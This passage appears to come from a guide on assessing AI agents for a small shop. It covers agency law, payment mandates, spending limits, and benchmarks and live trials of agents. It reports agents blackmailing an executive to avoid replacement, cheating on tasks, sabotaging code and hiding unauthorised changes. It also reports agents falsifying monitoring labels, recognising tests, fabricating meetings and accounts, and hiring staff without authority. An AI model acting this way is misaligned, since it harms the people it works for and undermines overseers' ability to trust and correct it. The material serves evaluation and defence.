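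The Air Canada decision is narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as a ruling that companies are bound by whatever their AI promises. The tribunal didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract or had authority to change the fare policy. Air Canada didn't supply the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. A small-claims tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts. The reasoning is still persuasive, because a business that gives customers information can check it more easily than they can.

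This makes free-text email a legal risk for the shop even if the agent can't spend money. If the general agent wrongly tells a customer by email that her repaired kettle is safe to use, and she is burned, the shop could be liable. The refund agent uses templates, and a lawyer could check them all in an afternoon.

### Acts that need a legal person

The shop's agent can buy kettles and hire a freelancer on the shop's behalf, but it can't itself own the kettles, employ the freelancer, or sue a courier that loses a parcel. Only a legal person can do these things, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to hold rights and duties. The American Act's definition of "person" lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies, but no computer programs. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal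 personality.

An assessor should keep these acts on her list, because the agent can often cause them in the shop's name. If it finds a freelancer to answer the phone every weekday, sets his hours and tells him how to do the work, the shop might legally become his employer and have to pay the minimum wage and employment taxes. The agent could also fill in an online claim form against the courier, though a court may require a lawyer or an authorised person to represent the shop.

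A more unusual possibility is a company that carries out an AI system's decisions with nobody in charge. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law on limited liability companies may already allow this. A person founds a company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the system decides, and then leaves. Because the company can own property, hire people and sue, the system would have most of the practical powers of a legal person without being one.

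Other scholars, such as Matthew Scherer, think courts would not read the statutes this way. Many of them dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and the argument works only if the operating agreement can override that rule. The disagreement matters less for most assessments, because a much simpler arrangement needs no loophole. The founder can stay on as owner and approve everything the system recommends without reading it. The founder can then be held legally responsible, but the system makes the decisions in practice.

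Some legislators want to rule out AI personhood in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers or directors, and would make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Under such laws, an agent couldn't be the defendant when it causes a loss. The shop's agent could still order 500 kettles, because it orders them in the shop's name.

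Desai and Riedl also oppose personhood, mainly because it could erode accountability. If software were a legal person with a shield against liability, a company could blame its losses on software that has no assets, much as the tribunal thought Air Canada was trying to do. They also cite Chopra and White, who concluded in 2011 that the law would have to accept legal personhood as artificial agents became more independent. At present, the accountability argument seems stronger, because the shop chose the agent and profits from it, and a supplier can collect a debt from the shop.

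### From mandate to settlement

Several companies have designed payment protocols to give sellers evidence that a buyer approved an agent's order. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2 uses "mandates", which are records of what the user wants and has approved. The user signs each mandate cryptographically, using a secret key to produce a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the content.

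Suppose the manager wants ten replacement kettles, is willing to pay up to $500, and is about to board a plane. The purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. She signs an intent mandate describing the goods, the price limit and a deadline.
2. The agent finds a seller, which returns a cart listing the exact goods, price and delivery terms.
3. If she were still at her desk, she would sign a cart mandate approving that exact cart. As she is in the air, the agent relies on the intent mandate.
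4. A payment mandate links the payment to the purchase and tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved.
5. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment.
6. The banks settle, which means that the seller's bank receives the money, usually a day or more later. The shop pays its card bill at the end of the month.

Each check provides evidence of something different:

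| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Someone with the manager's key approved these limits | Whether the limits say what she meant |
| Cart mandate | Someone with her key approved these goods at this price | Whether she read the terms |
| Payment mandate | The payment belongs to this purchase, and an agent was involved | Whether the purchase was sensible |
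| Bank approval | The account is open, has enough credit and shows no obvious sign of fraud | Whether the agent had authority |
| Settlement | The seller's bank has the money | Whether the goods will arrive, and what else the shop owes |

A signed mandate shows that the manager approved a purchase only if her key is protected from use by others. If she keeps the key on the agent's computer and the agent can use it without her, the agent could have signed the mandate itself.

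OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which focuses on checkout. The agent reads the seller's product information, fills a cart, starts the checkout and passes on a payment credential. The credential can be limited to one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time, so a dishonest seller can't use it for a second purchase elsewhere. The credential is good evidence of how much the seller may charge, but weaker evidence of what the buyer wanted.

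Mandates can also help answer the question about authority. If the agent shows the supplier a mandate for ten kettles and then orders 500, the supplier can hardly claim it reasonably believed the shop had approved 500. If the manager wrote the limit only in the agent's private instructions, the supplier had no way to know about it. Telling the supplier about a limit therefore protects the shop better than telling only the agent.

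These protections apply only to purchases that go through the protocol. The shop's general agent has a browser and a card number, so it can enter the number at any website's checkout without creating a mandate. An assessor who reads that an agent "supports AP2" should find out whether it can also pay in other ways.

The means of payment affects whether the shop can get its money back. AP2 works with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). A cardholder can dispute a charge, but a stablecoin payment generally can't be recovered unless the recipient returns it. Even with a card, the shop may struggle to argue that a bad purchase was unauthorised. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A bank would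 probably point out that the shop gave the agent the card to buy things.

### What a $500 limit lets through

Suppose the manager lowers her risk by limiting each payment to $500. The agent tries to order $2,000 of packaging, and the card is declined. It then places four $500 orders, which all go through. This can happen without the agent trying to evade the limit, because a model that gets an error message often tries a smaller request next, and it may treat four smaller orders as an ordinary solution.

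The manager can prevent this with a daily limit as well. But the next day the agent signs the shop up for a parcel-tracking service at $40 a month with a minimum term of 24 months. The first payment is $40, well below both limits, and the shop has committed itself to

$$24 \times \$40 = \$960.$$

Each of the following acts passes a limit of $500 per payment. The amounts are invented.

| Act | Largest payment today | Total paid today | Total committed |
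|---|---|---|---|
| One order of packaging | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Four orders of packaging | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Parcel-tracking subscription, 24-month term | $40 | $40 | $960 |
| 100 kettles at $18, on the supplier's monthly invoice | $0 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Email promising 300 customers a new $40 kettle | $0 | $0 | Up to $12,000 |

A daily limit of $2,000 would allow fifty of these subscriptions in one day, which would commit the shop to paying $48,000. The card might decline some of the later instalments, but the shop would still owe the money under the contracts, perhaps with late fees.

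An assessor therefore has to measure obligations as well as payments. For each act, she can estimate the least the shop could end up paying if it changed its mind the next morning. Let $p$ be the monthly price, $n$ the number of months in the minimum term, $k$ the months of notice needed to leave early, and $f$ the fee for leaving. If the contract allows early exit, the commitment is about

$$C = \min(pn,\; pk + f).$$

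The shop is committed to $40 + $100 = $140 if the tracking service accepts one month's notice and a $100 fee, but to the full $960 if there is no way to leave early. The size of the risk therefore depends on a clause that the payment system does not receive. A contract that renews automatically adds another full term if nobody cancels in time.

Some obligations have no stated amount. The tracking company's terms might require the shop to cover any legal claims arising from its use of the service, or to use no other tracking company for two years. An agent that clicks "I agree" accepts these terms along with the price. The assessor can't put them into the formula, so she should list them separately and consider requiring a person's approval for any whose potential loss she can't bound.

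The agent's authority for any of this depends on how one reads the manager's instruction. Read literally, a limit of $500 per payment allows four payments of $500. A human buyer would probably know that the limit was meant to stop him spending $2,000 without asking, and if he made these payments, a court might well find that he lacked actual authority. The packaging company, which saw only four ordinary orders, would probably still be entitled to its money. The manager would do better to write "never commit the shop to more than $500 in total without asking me, including future payments". But no bank will enforce this instruction, so it works only if the model follows it.

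### Agents that refuse to break the law

Limits and mandates control how an agent spends money, but much of what it could do wrong involves no payment. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse illegal orders from their principals. They are most concerned about high-stakes settings such as government, where an official who wants something illegal done usually needs help from other people, some of whom will refuse. Agents that obey every order, which they call "AI henchmen", would remove that obstacle.

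Earlier proposals of this kind usually translated a few laws into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for a word like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues think language models change this because they can read laws in ordinary language and apply them to new situations. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. They think agents could have duties without rights, so an agent could be legally forbidden to commit fraud without being able to own a house.

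The proposal faces several objections. Laws are vague, they conflict across borders, and lawyers disagree about them, so an agent that tries to obey them all might refuse a lot of harmless work. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and nobody has settled how to apply this to software. An agent that rigorously obeyed oppressive laws would also make oppression easier. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer some of these objections by starting with laws that are clear and widely shared, such as those against forging a signature, which an agent can follow without resolving every dispute about tax law.

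A more basic disagreement is over whether rules made for humans should apply to software. Desai and Riedl think they shouldn't, and warn that talking about software as if it had human capacities could lead to legal personhood and weaker accountability. O'Keefe and colleagues respond by separating duties from rights. That distinction is clear in theory, but a duty normally comes with a penalty, which has little effect on a language model. In practice, someone would have to enforce the duty against the developer or the user. The design requirement is therefore the useful part of the proposal for an assessor, who can test it by giving the agent illegal instructions and counting how often it refuses.

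An agent that obeyed every law could still ruin the shop, for example by buying 500 kettles or signing up for 50 subscriptions.

### Using agency law as a design guide

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems that people have had with human agents for centuries, such as unclear instructions, agents who exceed their authority and harm to third parties. They then look for ways to solve these problems in software. They don't want courts to apply agency law directly to AI agents, and they agree with the legal scholar Noam Kolt that the law's usual mechanisms have no simple equivalent for software.

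Desai and Riedl's solution relies partly on technology already in use. Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API), which accepts only certain kinds of request. American online retail, worth more than a trillion dollars, relies on such systems to verify purchases and control bots. Desai and Riedl think these systems will restrain AI agents too, and argue that such technical boundaries can be stronger than the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit.

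This is convincing for an agent that works only through a few well-designed APIs, such as the refund agent, but less so for the general agent. A supplier's API can reject an order with an invalid card or a missing address, but the supplier designed it to accept an order for 500 kettles from a valid account. The API protects the supplier from bad requests and has no information about what the manager wanted.

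The more original part of their argument concerns loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests before his own, act with reasonable care and keep the principal's property separate. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's usual account of agents includes nothing about loyalty or conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add these duties to the goals they train models towards. They also want agents to explain their actions beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes, and afterwards, so that users can correct them.

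The agent's loyalty matters because someone other than the shop usually makes it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a provider might charge sellers for listings or favour its own products, and that this could violate antitrust or consumer protection law. If the general agent keeps choosing the same courier, the manager may not be able to tell whether that courier is the cheapest or is paying the provider. She can ask the provider whether it takes money from sellers, and she can test the agent on twenty deliveries for which she already knows the best price.

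## Testing behaviour in simulated environments

Most testing starts in a simulation, because if the manager gave the general agent the shop's card to see how it handles money, she would have to pay for its mistakes. In the simulation, the supplier, the bank and the customers are all software, so the agent can order 500 kettles without spending real money, or write a rude email without a real person receiving it.

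### Building a test

A simulated test needs an environment, a task, a set of tools for the agent, and a grader that scores the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a useful example because its 108 tasks are a lot like the general agent's job. This benchmark (a standard set of tests) comes from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators.

The environment is a desktop running in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that testers can reset after every run. It includes copies of 31 websites for email, banking, team chat and other services. Live sites would be more realistic, but they change their layouts and block automated visitors, so two agents tested a month apart would face different problems. Every task starts with files, old messages and account records that are consistent with one another.

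In one task, the user wants help with an expenses claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts to bank charges and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. A language model plays the user and knows only a few facts about the task.

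The agent receives screenshots, controls the mouse and keyboard, and has up to 500 steps. The grader compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. Ordinary code does most of the grading. A language model judges questions such as whether an email suits its context, which make up about 12 percent of the total score. The testers keep a log of everything the agent saw and did, which Sager and colleagues call a trajectory.

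The shop could build a small version of this. The manager would need a fake supplier website, a mailbox containing a complaint about a broken kettle, a pretend card with $2,000 on it, and an instruction telling the agent to replace the kettle. Her grader would check that the agent had ordered exactly one kettle.

### Skill, compliance and unrequested harm

A skill test measures whether an agent can do a legitimate job. A compliance test measures whether it carries out a request it should refuse, such as writing fifty fake reviews of a kettle. Other tests measure unrequested harm, which is damage an agent does while working on a legitimate task. An agent might refuse to write the fake reviews and still publish customers' addresses while answering a complaint.

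An agent's skill also affects how safe it appears in tests. An agent that can't log in to a bank account will never misuse it, so it will look safe until an update lets it log in. An assessor who sees a low rate of harm should check how often the agent can complete the ordinary version of the same task.

### Long office tasks

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* reported in 2024 that the best model completed 12.24 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Models have since overtaken people on it, but a typical task took a person only about two minutes. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes about 1.6 hours.

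In June 2026, the best agent on the new test, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks at a cost of about $72 each. The percentage has risen since. These are some of the scores that Steel, a website that tracks benchmark results, had collected by late November:

| Model | Fully completed (%) | Average partial score (%) | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | The benchmark's authors |
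| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

The last score is twice the June record, but Anthropic's changes make it hard to compare with the others. An August revision also changed the benchmark's tasks and grading, and several developers report results for only some of the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) notes that, as of September, the official table had not been updated since 25 June. Real progress seems very likely, but its size is uncertain.

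How well an agent appears to perform also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts full completion, while Steel ranks agents by partial score, so the same agent may appear to fail two tasks in three on one and score 68 percent on the other. Full completion is the better guide for the manager, because an agent that orders a replacement kettle and emails the customer but sends the parcel to the wrong house could still pass most of the checkpoints.

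*OSWorld 2.0* also describes how the agents failed. They could generally click and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the approved sellers partway through. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. In a comparison by task length, no model completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that people could finish in under half an hour, only 11 percent were also easy for agents, partly because features such as moving pop-ups are trivial for a person but awkward for a system that works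 from occasional screenshots.

Few skill tests involve running a business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to manage. The agent had to email suppliers, pay for stock, set prices and cover a daily fee over a very long run. Some models made money in some runs, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. Those models are now obsolete, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still close to what the shop needs because it tests whether an agent can keep its accounts in order for months, rather than just handle one purchase.

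*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the skills an agent would need to acquire resources and copy itself without permission. In results that are now out of date, the best models of early 2025 could set up servers with cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks.

### Harm on request

*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), consists of 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. The agent gets simulated tools and scores as harmful only if it completes the task, so a model that agrees but then fails gets a low score. Several leading models of the time complied with many of the requests without being jailbroken. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) added 150 tasks to the original OSWorld desktop environment. These tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, instructions hidden in the material the agent reads, and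 the agent's own mistakes.

Developers now run similar tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work but also refused malicious requests least often. The two results are probably related. A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, so a compliance test also needs harmless requests that sound suspicious. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers should see fewer harmful responses than the testers did.

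Compliance tests matter to the manager even if she doesn't plan to ask the agent for anything illegal, because other people can send it requests too. A member of staff or a stranger who emails the shop could ask it for an employee's home address.

### Harm that nobody requested

*OSWorld 2.0* checks for side effects in some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing service, along with a secret access key that somebody had left in a settings file. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

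The researchers also read the logs of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see what the agents did when they got stuck. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14 percent it extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Some of this may be harmless, because reading a page's data directly can be quicker than scrolling. The researchers also had no comparable figures for people, who sometimes force-quit programs too. But an agent at the shop that can't get past a supplier's order form might likewise look for another way to place the order instead of asking.

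The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as Malmqvist's models proposed to do at tic-tac-toe. Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating in 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't judge how serious the cheating was. Still, the rates vary so much that the shop might reduce cheating more by choosing a different model than by rewriting its agent's instructions.

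### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known tests for harm that nobody requested are the 2025 experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. Researchers put 16 models from several developers to work in fictional companies, with access to email. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

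Critics called the scenarios contrived, and they are right that the results don't show how often this would happen. The researchers deliberately left the agent few alternatives, and real inboxes rarely contain a threat and the perfect means of stopping it at once. As Exame notes, the 96 percent figure doesn't describe everyday use. Some people also suspect that the model recognised a familiar kind of story and acted as the villain would.

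Anthropic said that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, and it didn't present the result as a forecast. It concluded that companies should be careful about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. On the point about role-playing, The Next Web (2026) observes that the harm is the same whether or not the model is playing a part. That seems right for an agent with a working email account, since the executive would receive the threat either way. The experiments show that the models could choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but not how often the general agent would do so in a kettle shop.

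*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then changed its training. The company wrote stories in which AI characters in similar predicaments behave well and explain their reasons, and trained its models on these stories. According to the company's account in The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original evaluation. This is a real improvement, but a narrow one, because the training stories were very similar to the test. Anthropic itself cautioned, according to Exame, that knowledge of the test might have influenced the scores and that the models might behave differently in other situations.

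Tests in new situations revealed new problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems, and coached people to leak confidential information. In one research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Once, it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work although the intended change had never been applied.

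Lynch and colleagues ran each model only 20 times and chose scenarios likely to expose failures, so they warn against using the results to rank models. They also distinguish helping a user do harm from acting against the user's instructions. If the agent helps with fraud, the manager needs it to refuse more requests. If it secretly changes files to get its own way, more refusals won't help, and she needs to restrict what it can change or check its work.

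### Which kinds of action the tests cover

The shop's general agent can edit files, send messages, make payments, enter contracts, hire people and publish content. The table groups the tests described above by the kind of action each mainly involves.

| Kind of action | Skill | Harm on request | Unrequested harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | *OSWorld 2.0* | *OS-Harm* | *OSWorld 2.0*; Lynch and colleagues |
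| Messages | *OSWorld 2.0*; *Vending-Bench* | *AgentHarm*; *OS-Harm* | Anthropic's simulated companies |
| Payments | *Vending-Bench* | Empty | Empty |
| Contracts | *Vending-Bench* (orders for stock); *RepliBench* (cloud servers) | Empty | Empty |
| Hiring | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Publishing | Anthropic's simulated influence campaign | Empty | *OSWorld 2.0* (the leaked access key) |

In the influence campaign test, Anthropic measured how well a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a covert propaganda operation. This tests skill at a harmful task, but doesn't show whether the model that customers use would agree to do it.

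Eight of the 18 cells are empty. *AgentHarm* and *OS-Harm* contain many tasks, so one of them may cover an empty cell, and Gray Swan's private scenarios might fill others. Several of the filled cells contain only weak evidence. An order for vending-machine stock is a much simpler contract than a 24-month subscription with an exit fee, and a single leaked key is only anecdotal evidence. The manager would find plenty of evidence about how agents handle spreadsheets but very little about the acts most likely to leave the shop in debt.

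Part of the reason is probably convenience. A program can quickly check whether a file contains the right number, but to test hiring, somebody has to simulate a freelancer who asks questions, haggles and perhaps refuses, and then decide what the agent has committed the shop to.

Government offices have the same trouble finding tests that match their work. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to sort through more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. They wanted tests that:

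- link tasks into a whole process;
- use realistic work;
- reflect what public bodies do;
- report what the agent costs to run;
- report whether it treats different groups fairly.

No benchmark met all five criteria. Only eight tested whole processes specific to the public sector, and 77.6 percent of the papers reported neither cost nor fairness.

The model probably missed some suitable benchmarks when sorting the papers. On a sample that people also labelled, it marked 15.2 percent of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the people marked 23.5 percent. The main conclusion still holds, because only one paper in the whole collection reported both cost and fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that researchers build what is technically easiest. They advise treating each missing feature as a limit on what an organisation can learn from a score. The manager can treat the empty cells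 the same way, since a good score on files gives her no reason to stop worrying about contracts.

### The agent never had the chance to do harm

Suppose the manager runs her simulated kettle order 100 times, and the agent never overspends. If the fake supplier's checkout doesn't work, she learns nothing from this result, because no agent could have overspent there. She also learns nothing from any run in which the agent failed before reaching the checkout.

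*OSWorld 2.0* addresses a similar problem with difficulties deliberately included in its tasks, such as a contradiction between two records. The researchers label a run "handled" if the agent met the difficulty and coped, "blocked" if the difficulty made it fail, and "untested" if it never reached the difficulty or found a way round it. The manager could label her runs the same way. If the logs show that the agent reached a working checkout in only 30 of the 100 runs, only those 30 count as clean results.

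Anyone who tests an agent in a simulated environment before using it needs to check the list of tools in the log. If the simulated agent had only a browser and the real one will have a command line, they haven't tested the agent they plan to use.

### The simulated people are too agreeable

A fake supplier that accepts every order, or a fake customer who agrees to everything, can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. Harmful plans succeed too easily, because a real supplier might have phoned to ask about an order for 500 kettles. But the agent also never has to deal with a refusal, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* behaved worst when something blocked them.

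The model that plays the other people may also share the agent's blind spots. In the runs reported in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), Qwen 3.7-Plus did the task, played the user and did the model-based part of the grading. If that model treats an unclear request as clear, it may miss the problem in all three roles. The benchmark's own evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both user and judge, and also tested it as an agent. This overlap probably made little difference to the scores, since ordinary code did most of the grading, but it would matter a lot in a test where a model decides whether the agent behaved acceptably.

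The manager can use the log to count how often the simulated people said no, asked a question or failed to answer. If they approved all 200 requests, she should script some refusals and run the test again. She should also look for answers that contain information the person couldn't have had, such as the shop's order codes in a customer's reply.

### The grader looks only at the task

The manager's grader checks only that the agent ordered one kettle, so the run passes even if the agent also signed up for a $40-a-month tracking service. Graders can also miss failures in the task itself. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a grader that is meant to confirm the shortest walking route but checks only the places along the way, so a driving route passes.

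The assessor should compare everything in the environment before and after the run, including orders, sent messages, accounts, shared files and running programs. Any change that wasn't part of the task needs an explanation. The assessor also needs the log, because the comparison can miss something the agent did and then undid.

Graders also fail agents that did nothing wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 the agent had done the task acceptably, and in 7 the task was impossible. One of the impossible tasks required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Altogether, 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0 percent). The error rate ranged from zero in 24 verdicts for a benchmark that checked records in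 business software to more than a fifth for two that used web tasks.

These errors make agents look less skilled than they are. Failures wrongly recorded as successes matter more for safety, but Dong and colleagues looked only at runs recorded as failures, so their study gives no rate for that error.

Their audit also shows how hard logs are to read. Two language models labelled all 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74. People then reviewed every disagreement. Logs have to be complete, because without screenshots, tool responses and times, a reader may be unable to tell a bad decision from a broken website. Searches of very large collections can also miss incidents. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where models might have reached the internet during security tests, and the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a further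 incident. The manager has far fewer logs and could read a random twenty from start to finish.

### The model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that its environment is simulated. In the blackmail experiments, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. This counts against the idea that Claude committed blackmail only because it thought the scenario was fictional. It doesn't prove that recognising the test changed Claude's behaviour, because the runs may have differed in other ways.

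The simplest way to check whether a model recognised a test is to search its logs. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a remark such as "this inbox looks artificial" is a clear sign of recognition. The lack of such a remark is much weaker evidence that the model didn't notice. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although other analysis suggested it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. He agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't yet distorting the results much, but he expected later models to get better at recognising tests and to mention it less.

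The next models only partly followed his prediction. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, reports that the model mentioned tests more often than other recent Claude models. A separate automated measure gave the opposite result, and Anthropic believed that measure was wrong. If a developer with full access to its own model gets conflicting results, the manager is unlikely to settle the question from a few logs.

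OpenAI's models raise the same doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's figures, at 0.8 percent. The model may be more honest, or it may be honest when it suspects that somebody is checking.

The manager can at least make her simulation harder to recognise. An inbox containing only one complaint, from a customer called Test User, is obviously a test. She could fill it with a few hundred old messages, after changing the names and addresses, and include the usual spam and delivery notices. Then she could run the same task in the bare inbox and the full one. If the agent overspends more often in the full inbox, she should distrust the results from the bare one. If the two rates match, the agent may have recognised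 both tests or neither, and she would have to compare those rates with how often it overspends when the money and the customers are real.

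## Trials with real money, real people and the live internet

In a live trial, the agent deals with real customers, suppliers or strangers, and uses money or accounts that belong to somebody. The people and companies in a simulation do only what a programmer or a model makes them do, so a live trial can expose problems that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as a customer who proposes an illegal contract.

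Live trials are worse than simulations in other respects. The manager can't run the same afternoon a thousand times. There is usually only one shop, with no similar one to compare it with, and staff step in when something looks expensive. If the agent harms somebody, she can't undo it by resetting the computer.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees spending real money. Its email tool couldn't send anything to the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

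The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount until one of them pointed out that they made up almost all of its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so a compliance test alone would have given an assessor little warning of the losses.

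On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and told customers it would wear a blue blazer to deliver their goods. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The invented meeting is a good reason for an assessor to keep a separate log, because an agent's own notes can be wrong.

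In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the shop got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), customer records, a browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It also expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. The agent still couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what an agent does with a payment card.

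It is also hard to tell which change improved the results. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the models and tools also changed, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to keep the first one disciplined, but this may have made things worse. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The second agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. If the shop's manager wants a second agent to approve the general agent's purchases, she should test whether it ever rejects any.

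Several failures in the second phase involved authority. When an employee suggested fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeping agent had no authority to employ anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced it, without evidence, that his part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent ended up announcing that a member of staff was now the real chief executive, and the people running the trial had to take back control.

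A tester simulating a dishonest customer would probably write one who asks for free goods, and seems unlikely to write a test about onion futures.

### A store with a lease and employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave its agent much more to do. The agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Its job was to design the shop, choose the goods and hire the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the only conditions were to spend less than the budget and make a profit. The shop sells stationery, candles, board games and books, including some about machine intelligence, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*.

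The agent didn't sign the lease. Andon Labs did, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, and Axel Backlund, one of the company's two founders, says the same in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The rent is $7,500 a month for three years, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, so the company committed itself to

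$$36 \times \$7{,}500 = \$270{,}000,$$

unless the lease allows it to leave early. That is 2.7 times the agent's budget. The largest commitment in the trial was therefore one that people made, and a limit on the agent's spending didn't cover it.

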